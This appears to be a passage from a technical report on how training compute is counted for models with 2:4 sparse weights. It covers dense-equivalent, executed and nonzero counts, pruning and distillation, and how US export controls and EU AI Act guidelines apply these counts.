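((p(1 − S)^q + r) / (p + r))^(−1/β)

For the language models, p is 16.8, q is 0.722, r is 45.0 and β is 0.245. At 50 percent sparsity, the fraction is 55.2/61.8, or 0.893, and the multiplier is about 1.59. A half-sparse model with N nonzero weights therefore performs about as well as a dense model with 1.59N weights, fewer than the 2N it has when zeros are counted. The law also predicted the loss of a 2.3-billion-parameter model at 75 percent sparsity fairly closely, though that model had almost seven times as many nonzero weights as any model used to fit the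 law.

Frantar and colleagues fitted the hardware patterns separately, on fewer runs, and found a multiplier of 1.56 for 2:4. In the example, 75 billion nonzero weights would then be equivalent to 117 billion dense ones, and the corresponding compute would be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The multiplier for the sparser 1:4 pattern was only slightly higher, at 1.62, compared with 2.16 for unrestricted sparsity at the same level.

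These models were dense for part of their training, unlike the one in the example. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, came closer to the example by pruning the weights of Llama-type models before every forward pass from the start of training. They estimated that each parameter in a half-sparse model is worth 0.871 of a parameter in a dense model. That would make the example's 150 billion parameters equivalent to 131 billion dense ones.

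However, their main runs let the zeros fall anywhere in a row. In a test with 100 million parameters, the 2:4 pattern ended with a loss of 3.274, against 3.223 for looser patterns. Hu and colleagues' dense GPT-2 models allow a rough comparison, since their loss fell by 0.289 between 124 and 350 million parameters. At that rate, the gap of 0.051 is equivalent to losing about a sixth of the parameters, which lowers 0.871 to about 0.73. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) also notes that the 2025 law rests on limited experiments with sparsity.

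In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler rule that uses the ordinary scaling law for dense models but replaces the parameter count with its average over training. They fitted the rule to 30 runs, with models of 58 to 468 million parameters and final sparsities from 0 to 80 percent. Its predictions were off by 0.016 on average, and by 0.03 at 60 percent sparsity, where they were least accurate. In a more direct test, they trained pairs of sparse and dense models with the same average parameter count on the same number of tokens. The paired models reached similar final losses, as they did in a further test above a billion parameters.

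If the developer in the example had used Frantar and colleagues' gradual schedule, the average share of nonzero weights would have been:

0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69

This corresponds to 103 billion parameters and 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If half the weights are zero throughout, Jin and colleagues' rule gives 75 billion parameters, the same as the nonzero count. But their runs removed weights permanently, and the rule counts only weights that receive gradient updates. In straight-through training, every weight receives gradient updates, so the rule may not apply.

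*Sparse-BitNet* reports results less favourable to sparsity. It trained a 16-bit model with half a billion parameters from scratch, keeping four of every eight weights, and perplexity was 18.8 percent higher than for a dense model of the same shape. In the same study, increasing the size of a dense model from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters lowered perplexity from 21.91 to 18.10. If that trend also holds for smaller models, the sparse model was about as good as a dense one with only 37 percent as many parameters, which is fewer than the number of nonzero weights in the sparse model. The sparse 16-bit model was a baseline for a different method, so better tuning might have helped it. The penalty for a milder pattern, with two zeros in every eight weights, also shrank as models grew, from 5.5 percent at half a billion parameters to 2.8 percent at three billion.

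The table applies these results to the 150-billion-parameter example.

| Basis | Equivalent dense parameters | Equivalent compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frantar and colleagues (2025), zeros anywhere in a row | 131 billion | 1.18 × 10^25 |
| Frantar and colleagues (2023), gradual pruning to 2:4 | 117 billion | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| The 2025 result with a rough correction for 2:4 | 109 billion | 9.8 × 10^24 |
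| Jin and colleagues, half the weights active throughout | 75 billion | 6.75 × 10^24 |
| *Sparse-BitNet*, 16-bit baseline with 4:8 weights | 56 billion | 5.0 × 10^24 |

The second and third rows deserve the most weight because they come from sweeps over several model sizes and concern the 2:4 pattern itself. Their estimates for the example are close to 10^25 FLOP, between the nonzero and dense-equivalent counts. They are also near the executed count of 9 × 10^24, but probably by coincidence, since simulating the mask would raise the executed count by half without improving the model. The largest model behind these rows is about 65 times smaller than the example, so none of the estimates can establish whether a real model's capability corresponds to more or less than 10^25 FLOP.

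The nonzero count can also stay the same when a model's capability improves. *Sparse-IFT* (Thangarasa, Saxena and colleagues, 2023) made layers wider and sparser at once, keeping the number of operations on nonzero weights constant. With 75 percent of the weights at zero, for example, a layer can be twice as wide in both directions. At 90 percent sparsity, this raised the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 by 3.5 percentage points. The dense-equivalent count would rise about tenfold for the same change, so it is hardly a better measure of the gain.

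The method of choosing the mask also affects accuracy. In smaller tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the dense network scored 77.0 percent. Versions with the same nonzero count and 90 percent sparsity scored 78.2 percent with a fixed random mask and 80.1 percent with a mask that changed during training.

### How other cases are counted

Mixture-of-experts models are the closest precedent. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) follows the usual practice of calculating their training compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, using all the parameters instead of the active ones would raise the count 18-fold, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

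Estimators leave out the weights in an unused expert because the chip doesn't multiply by them for that token, even though they aren't zero. The convention therefore counts executed operations rather than nonzero ones. In the example, this gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP if the chip skips zeros and 1.35 × 10^25 if the software only simulates sparsity.

The comparison between 2:4 sparsity and mixture-of-experts models is imperfect, because skipping an expert saves all three multiplications and works on any chip. An estimator can therefore calculate a mixture-of-experts model's executed operations from its published design, but also needs to know the hardware and the mask for a model with 2:4 weights.

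Attention raises the same problem in dense models. In a typical language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 useful pairs out of n², or about half. Counting every pair is like counting dense-equivalent operations, while counting only useful pairs is like counting nonzero ones. Software usually computes slightly more than half of the pairs, because it skips unused pairs only in whole blocks. With 8,192 tokens and blocks of 128 × 128, it computes 2,080 of 4,096 blocks, or 50.8 percent.

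There is no agreed convention for which operations to count, and DeepSeek reports two throughput figures for V3, each using a different method. The figures differ by 12 percent, which is small compared with the factor of two between dense and nonzero counts for 2:4 sparse weights. Readers can convert one figure to the other because DeepSeek states what each includes.

Research on sparse training has its own convention, which mostly comes from Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*. Their method, RigL, regularly drops the smallest weights and activates others where the gradient is largest. They write f_S for the operations in a sparse forward pass and f_D for those in a dense one, and count the backward pass as twice the forward pass. An ordinary sparse step then takes 3f_S. RigL needs a full weight gradient only when it changes the mask. If it does so after every 100 ordinary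 steps, the average is:

(100 × 3f_S + 2f_S + f_D) / 101

With half the weights at zero, this is 50.2 percent of a dense step, so the example would come to 6.77 × 10^24 FLOP. An earlier method, SNFS, calculates the full weight gradient at every step. Evci and colleagues count 2f_S + f_D for each SNFS step, or two thirds of a dense step. The example would then come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the executed count on sparse tensor cores.

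These counts assume hardware that can skip every zero, whatever its position. RigL trained the image classifier ResNet-50 at 80 percent sparsity to 74.6 percent accuracy, using 0.23 times the dense model's training operations. Training five times as long raised accuracy to 76.6 percent, close to the dense model's 76.8, with a reported 1.14 times the dense model's training operations. A GPU that skipped no zeros would have performed about five times as many operations in the longer run as in dense training.

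Researchers still use RigL's convention. *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) uses it to estimate that a new method needs 0.06 times the operations of dense training on one image model. The paper labels these figures theoretical. By contrast, *BARTER* (2026), which introduces a method for standard dense software, assigns RigL and several similar methods exactly the same training compute as dense training. Readers could therefore conclude that RigL saves most of the training compute or none of it, depending on which paper they read.

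The choice of count can also determine whether sparsity looks worthwhile. Frantar and colleagues' 2023 study compared models with the same number of nonzero weights and the same training compute. It measured training length relative to "Chinchilla-optimal" training, the length that gives a dense model the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. When the study assumed that hardware exploits every zero as soon as it appears, 50 percent sparsity became the best choice at less than twice that length for image models and less than three times for language models. When it counted all operations as dense, the thresholds rose to about 5 times for image models and 70 times for language models.

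*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports results under both counts. The study covers 500 language models trained on between 0.5 and 2.6 billion distinct tokens, with the data repeated up to 16 times. Sparse models gained more from repeated data, and moderate sparsity gave the lowest losses at larger budgets under either count. The size of the compute saving, however, depends on the count. With 1.3 billion distinct tokens, the paper's scaling law predicts that a model with about 60 percent of its weights at zero could match the best dense model with about eight times less compute. That figure appears to count only nonzero weights. A dense-equivalent count would be 2.5 times higher for the sparse model and would reduce the saving to about 3.2 times.

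### Checking the counts, and gaming them

The dense-equivalent count is the easiest to check. It needs the layer shapes, which anyone can read from a downloadable model, and the number of training tokens, which outsiders have to get from the developer whichever way they count operations. It doesn't depend on the chip, the software or the training schedule.

A developer can lower the dense count by describing the same arithmetic differently. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix whose only nonzero values are in two 500 × 500 blocks on the diagonal has a million weights when described as one layer, but half a million when described as two separate layers side by side, with identical results. A developer who wants a large count for publicity can train a very wide model whose weights are mostly zeros.

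Nonzero weights are easy to count once a model is published, but only for the finished model. *CAST* (2025) describes a training method that keeps forward passes dense until the end, when the model becomes sparse. The final weights could have the same 2:4 pattern as the example, even though the forward passes in training skipped no operations. A rule based on final weights would give any developer an incentive to prune in the last hours of a dense run and report half the compute.

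The nonzero count can also overstate the operations executed. Madhyastha and colleagues' recipe for a 7-billion-parameter model uses 3.5 dense steps for every sparse one, with the dense steps last. If the example followed that schedule with sparse weights, it would execute about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, but the finished model would have no 2:4 pattern, so the nonzero count would be 1.35 × 10^25. Such a run has to be counted step by step to be accurate.

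Some models also contain many zeros that were not introduced to reduce computation. In BitNet models, every weight is −1, 0 or 1. About 42 percent of the weights in a two-billion-parameter version are zero after ordinary training, according to *Sparse-BitNet*, but not in a pattern that a sparse tensor core could use. Counting only nonzero operations would still reduce the counted training compute of those layers by about 42 percent.

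Executed operations are the hardest to verify, because the same finished weights could have resulted from 9 × 10^24 operations or 1.35 × 10^25. Published research can also obscure how many operations were executed. Jin and colleagues report "effective compute", which falls in proportion to sparsity, but their software only masked the pruned weights. They note that actual compute could be up to five times higher at 80 percent sparsity. Since their schedule kept about 40 percent of the weights on average at that level, the ratio of actual to effective compute over a whole run would be closer to 2.5.

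An inspector would need logs of which multiplications used sparse instructions, or readings from hardware counters like those Pedersen and colleagues compared with MFU. If a developer publishes the layer shapes, the number of tokens, the share of steps with a mask and which multiplications skipped zeros, others can calculate all three counts, and the developer has less room to choose the most convenient one.

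### Models pruned after dense training

If the developer had instead trained the 150-billion-parameter model densely and pruned it to 2:4 afterwards, the chips would have executed all 1.35 × 10^25 operations before any weights were removed, so pruning would not reduce that total. Retraining on another 15 billion tokens would add about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, or 0.1 percent.

Real retraining runs are often this small. *SparseForge* used 5 billion tokens to turn LLaMA-2-7B into a 2:4 model, while the dense original was trained on 2 trillion. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, retraining the pruned Llama 3.1 8B on a billion tokens took four H100s about 16 hours. The run used about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, including forward passes through the dense original, which the retraining method needs for comparison. Training the original took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much.

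The same problem arises with NVIDIA's Minitron models, even though they have no zeroed weights. Like the company's later MLPerf entry, they are dense models with fewer or narrower layers than the original, and NVIDIA then trains them to imitate it. Their dense-equivalent and nonzero operation counts are therefore identical, and the compute used to train the original cannot be read directly from their weights. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) explains that only the largest model in a family has to be trained from scratch, and that the smaller ones are derived from it.

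*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that Minitron 8B, pruned from the 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, needed 40 times fewer tokens than NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron-3 8B. The reduction in operations is smaller, because the parent model also processes every token. Retraining takes six operations per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model and two for its parent, or 78 billion per token, compared with 48 billion for training the smaller model alone. Minitron's retraining therefore took about a twenty-fifth of Nemotron-3 8B's training compute, unless NVIDIA had stored the parent's outputs in advance.

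Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, which NVIDIA made from Llama 3.1 8B, illustrates how much training a model can inherit from its parent. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), about a Polish model made with the same approach, puts Minitron's retraining at less than 3 percent of the original training data. The parent was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the retraining used less than 450 billion.

| Part of the calculation | Compute (FLOP) |
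| --- | --- |
| Parent: 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Retraining the 4-billion model, at most | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| Parent's forward passes during retraining, at most | 0.7 × 10^22 |
| Total with the parent | 7.4 × 10^23 |
| For comparison: a 4-billion model trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^23 |

If the count excludes the parent model's training compute, the pruned model appears to have taken at least 20 times less compute than the one trained from scratch. That would be a misleading guide to its capability, since *Bielik-Minitron-7B* cites improvements of up to 16 percent on MMLU over models of the same size trained from scratch. If the count includes the parent's compute, the pruned model appears to have taken twice as much as the one trained from scratch. This probably overstates its capability, because a model usually loses some capability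 when pruned to half its parameters.

In 2023, Frantar and colleagues measured how much a comparison can depend on whether the parent model's training is counted. They trained image models on 16 billion images, then pruned them with an extra 5.6 percent of the original training budget. To match the half-sparse results, a model that became sparse during its first training would have needed 4.4 to 4.9 times as much data as the pruning stage alone, but only about a quarter as much as the parent's training and the pruning combined. Pruning is therefore more efficient only for someone who already has a trained model.

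An estimate of the compute used to produce a single pruned model should include all of its dense parent's training, but a company's total should count that training only once. Otherwise, three models pruned from the same parent would add the same training run to the total three times.

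## How laws and reporting standards treat sparsity

US export controls set limits on a chip's peak throughput, and a note to the rules excludes the sparse peak. The EU's AI Act sets a limit on the operations used to train a model, but the official guidance on counting them doesn't mention sparsity.

### The dense-matrix note in US export controls

Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rates them by total processing performance, or TPP:

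TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. Doubling it gives the usual figure in TFLOP/s, so TPP is that figure times the number of bits in each input value (or in the larger input, if they differ). The H100's dense 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its dense 8-bit peak is twice as high, but each value has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts.

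Multiplying by bit length stops low precision from inflating the rating, but it does not correct for sparsity. The bureau therefore added a note that, for chips that process both sparse and dense matrices, TPP is the value for "dense matrices (e.g., without sparsity)". Under another note, TPP is based on the highest throughput that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. Without the dense-matrix note, that would be the sparse figure for the H100, and its TPP would come to about 31,700.

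The H100 is far above the main 2023 threshold of 4,800 whether TPP is calculated from its dense or sparse peak, so the note matters more for slower chips. Take a hypothetical data-centre chip with a dense 16-bit peak of 160 TFLOP/s and a die area of 800 square millimetres. Its TPP is 2,560 and its performance density (TPP divided by die area) is 3.2. This puts it in the lower tier, 3A090.b, where the 2023 text makes a licence exception available to data-centre chips. With the sparse peak, its TPP would be 5,120 and it would move to the upper tier, where data-centre chips can't use that exception.

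The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter must meet several other conditions. The bureau names NVIDIA's H200 as a chip that qualifies. The H200 has the same dense peak as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,800. Counting the sparse peak would raise its TPP to 31,700 and disqualify the chip.

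The Bureau of Industry and Security has revised its chip rules several times since 2023, including in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). But the H200 example works only if total processing performance (TPP) still means the dense value, which is good evidence that the revisions kept that definition.

AMD has much less room under the same limit. The dense peak of its MI300X gives a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below 21,000. (The rule's AMD example is a later chip, the MI325X.)

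Exporters also have to get an independent US laboratory to confirm specifications such as TPP, and the laboratory may test a sample from each batch. If a chip's TPP is very close to the limit, a speed test alone can't show which side it falls on, because chips run real multiplications well below their theoretical peak. The laboratory would also have to calculate the peak from the chip's design and clock speed, and run the test without sparse instructions.

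### Rubin and the limit on remote access

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends US controls to computing power that Chinese companies use remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, at one data centre or across linked ones.

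The next table shows roughly how many chips reach that limit, using the makers' published peaks and the definition of TPP in 3A090.

| Chip | TPP, dense | TPP if sparse counted | Chips for 12 million, dense | Chips for 12 million, sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 31,700 | 760 | 380 |
| MI300X | 20,900 | 41,800 | 570 | 290 |
| B200 (HGX) | 36,000 | 72,000 | 330 | 170 |
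| B300 (HGX) | 54,000 | 72,000 | 220 | 170 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 200,000 | 86 | 60 |

The B300's dense TPP comes from its printed dense 4-bit peak, not from half the sparse one.

Rubin chips come in racks of 72. One rack has a dense TPP of about 10.1 million, under the limit, but its sparse TPP would be 14.4 million, over the limit. A data centre could therefore give a Chinese company access to a whole rack without a licence only if the dense figure applies.

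The note's wording is harder to apply to Rubin than to earlier chips. NVIDIA labels the 50 PFLOP/s figure as sparse, and on that reading TPP is calculated from the dense figure of 35 PFLOP/s. But the user supplies dense matrices and the chip prunes them, so a regulator could argue that 50 PFLOP/s is a rate for processing dense matrices. The first reading is more natural, because the hardware reaches 50 PFLOP/s only after discarding values.

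The note's dense rating doesn't count a chip's extra speed on sparse models, so a maker could in principle design a chip with a modest dense peak and a very high sparse one. This hardly matters for chips up to Blackwell, since few developers use 2:4 weights and those who do gain much less than a factor of two. If Rubin's sparse mode works as well as NVIDIA claims, without requiring developers to prune the model first, a dense rating will understate how fast the chip can run trained models.

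The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security had intended that rule to control the spread of the most advanced models and large clusters of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rescission removes 4E091, the control list's classification for model weights. The remaining thresholds in 3A090 are based on what chips could do, so an exporter doesn't have to estimate utilisation or decide how to count a training run.

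### The EU threshold for trained models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The model then counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. A developer can contest that classification but must base the argument on the model's capabilities, so a large share of zero weights would not be enough.

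The rules for counting come from the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission describes two approaches, which match the hardware-based and operation-counting estimates.

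The hardware-based formula uses each chip's "peak theoretical performance", but the Commission doesn't specify whether that peak is dense or sparse, or what utilisation should count. Its worked examples are more helpful. For a language model that took 370,000 hours on H100s, it uses 989 TFLOP/s and 50 percent utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.50 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The sparse peak would have given 1.3 × 10^24. For an image model trained on A100s, the Commission assumes 300 TFLOP/s, close to the dense peak of 312 and less than half the sparse peak. The text does not mention sparsity, but both examples use dense peaks.

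A developer who substituted 1,979 TFLOP/s and kept the 50 percent would double the estimate. The error would then be half the reported figure, which exceeds the permitted 30 percent.

The operation-counting approach multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For "some dense" large language models, the Commission accepts 6 × total parameters × tokens as an approximation. "Dense" is ambiguous here, as it is in Meta's description of Llama 3, because it may exclude only mixture-of-experts models or also models with pruned weights.

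The instructions also require all operations to count equally whatever their precision, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. The US approach instead scales the result by bit length. Developers may leave out calculations that the software repeats to save memory, so the total can be lower than the number of operations the chips performed.

*Training compute thresholds*, an external scientific study on the EU's rules, covers the same two methods. It also discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and the need for standardised methods. Sparse training is a good example of why such methods are needed.

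### Applying the guidelines to a 2:4 model

The earlier example was a 150-billion-parameter model with 2:4 weights throughout training. Its dense-equivalent count, 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold. Its executed count, which is 9 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips skip zeros wherever they can, and its nonzero count, 6.75 × 10^24 FLOP, are both below it.

The guidelines can support either of the first two totals. If the model counts as dense, the approximation applies to all 150 billion parameters and gives 1.35 × 10^25. If it doesn't, the developer counts the operations performed in each pass. Multiplications that the chip skips are hard to describe as performed, so this method gives 9 × 10^24.

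The executed count looks like the better reading, because the general method refers to operations performed and the 6 × parameters × tokens formula only approximates that method. The usual count for mixture-of-experts models also supports this reading. The nonzero count has the least support, since it leaves out operations the chips perform.

The hardware-based approach doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the run takes 7.6 million H100-hours, which is the dense version's time with the best whole-model speedup that Mozaffari and colleagues measured. At their full dense peak, the chips could do 2.7 × 10^25 operations in that time. The estimate then depends on the utilisation figure:

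| Utilisation figure | Peak | Estimate (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33%, from executed operations | Dense | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| 40%, borrowed from a dense run | Dense | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| 50%, from MFU, which includes the zeros | Dense | 1.35 × 10^25 |
| 40%, borrowed from a dense run | Sparse | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The 33 and 50 percent figures are both correct for the same run. The 40 percent figure, taken from elsewhere, matches neither count, and the result calculated from it exceeds the threshold by less than the permitted error.

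A run that mixes sparse and dense multiplications also needs a blended peak. The Commission gives a formula for clusters with different types of chip, which averages the peaks in proportion to the number of each. That formula is wrong for one chip switching between modes, because sparse operations take up less of its time. If two thirds of the dense-equivalent operations can use the sparse rate, the plain average of the H100's peaks is 1,649 TFLOP/s, but the rate at which the chip could actually finish them is:

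3 / (1/1,979 + 1/1,979 + 1/989) ≈ 1,484 TFLOP/s

The plain average is 11 percent too high, which would use up more than a third of the error margin.

The margin is also too small to cover the difference between the counts. A reported 1.35 × 10^25 covers true values down to 9.45 × 10^24, which is just above the executed count. A reported 9 × 10^24 covers values up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is below the dense-equivalent count. The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to get, for example before training has finished. A developer who knows all three counts exactly is unsure only which one the definition requires, and should ask the Commission or report more than one number.

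The problem is probably hypothetical for current frontier models, since the evidence suggests that developers train them densely. It also doesn't arise if the software only simulates the mask, because both readings then give the same answer.

### Models pruned from a larger one

The European Commission's guidelines are clearer about models that developers prune after training. If a model starts from existing weights, its training compute includes the compute that produced them. A developer who trained a model densely and then pruned it to 2:4 would therefore report the whole dense run plus any retraining, so pruning after training can't bring the total under the threshold.

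Technology's Legal Edge similarly concludes that a smaller or more efficient variant of a general-purpose model still counts as a general-purpose model under the Act.

Distillation complicates this, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. NVIDIA's Minitron models get both their starting weights and the outputs they imitate from the parent, so both provisions apply. For Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, the total is about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP with the parent's training compute and at most 1.8 × 10^22 without it, a difference of a factor of about 40.

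The sounder reading is to include the parent's training compute in the pruned model's total, because that training produced weights that are still in the smaller model, and the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The exclusion fits better when the new model starts from random weights and learns only from the parent's outputs. Two models of the same size and similar ability could therefore have very different official totals, depending on whether the developer pruned the parent or trained a new model on its outputs.

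The Commission doesn't directly say whether the parent's forward passes count during this kind of retraining. It does count forward passes that generate synthetic data, unless the data is public, and under the general rule the parent's passes should count too.

### What a clear report would state

A compute report that doesn't specify whether utilisation is relative to the dense or sparse peak can leave the total uncertain by a factor of two. If a developer reports 7.6 million H100-hours at 25 percent utilisation, a reader who assumes the dense peak gets 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while one who assumes the sparse peak gets 1.35 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25.

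The following items would remove the ambiguity. The right-hand column fills them in for the hypothetical 2:4 run.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Chip and version | H100 SXM |
| Chip-hours, and whether they include lost time | 7.6 million, excluding failures and restarts |
| Number format of the multiplications | 16-bit |
| Peak per chip, marked dense or sparse | 989 TFLOP/s, dense |
| Utilisation, and which operations it counts | 33%, executed operations |
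| Which weights have the pattern, and during which steps | All weights, every step |
| Which multiplications skip zeros | Forward pass and input gradient |
| Repeated calculations | Excluded |
| Compute from earlier models | None |
| Total, with its counting rule | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP executed; 1.35 × 10^25 dense-equivalent |

Readers can convert between the two totals using the sparsity pattern and the list of multiplications that skip zeros. They can also check the dense-equivalent total against the parameter and token counts, since it should equal six times their product, apart from attention. If all of a model's weights are dense, the developer can say so in place of both sparsity rows and give a single total.
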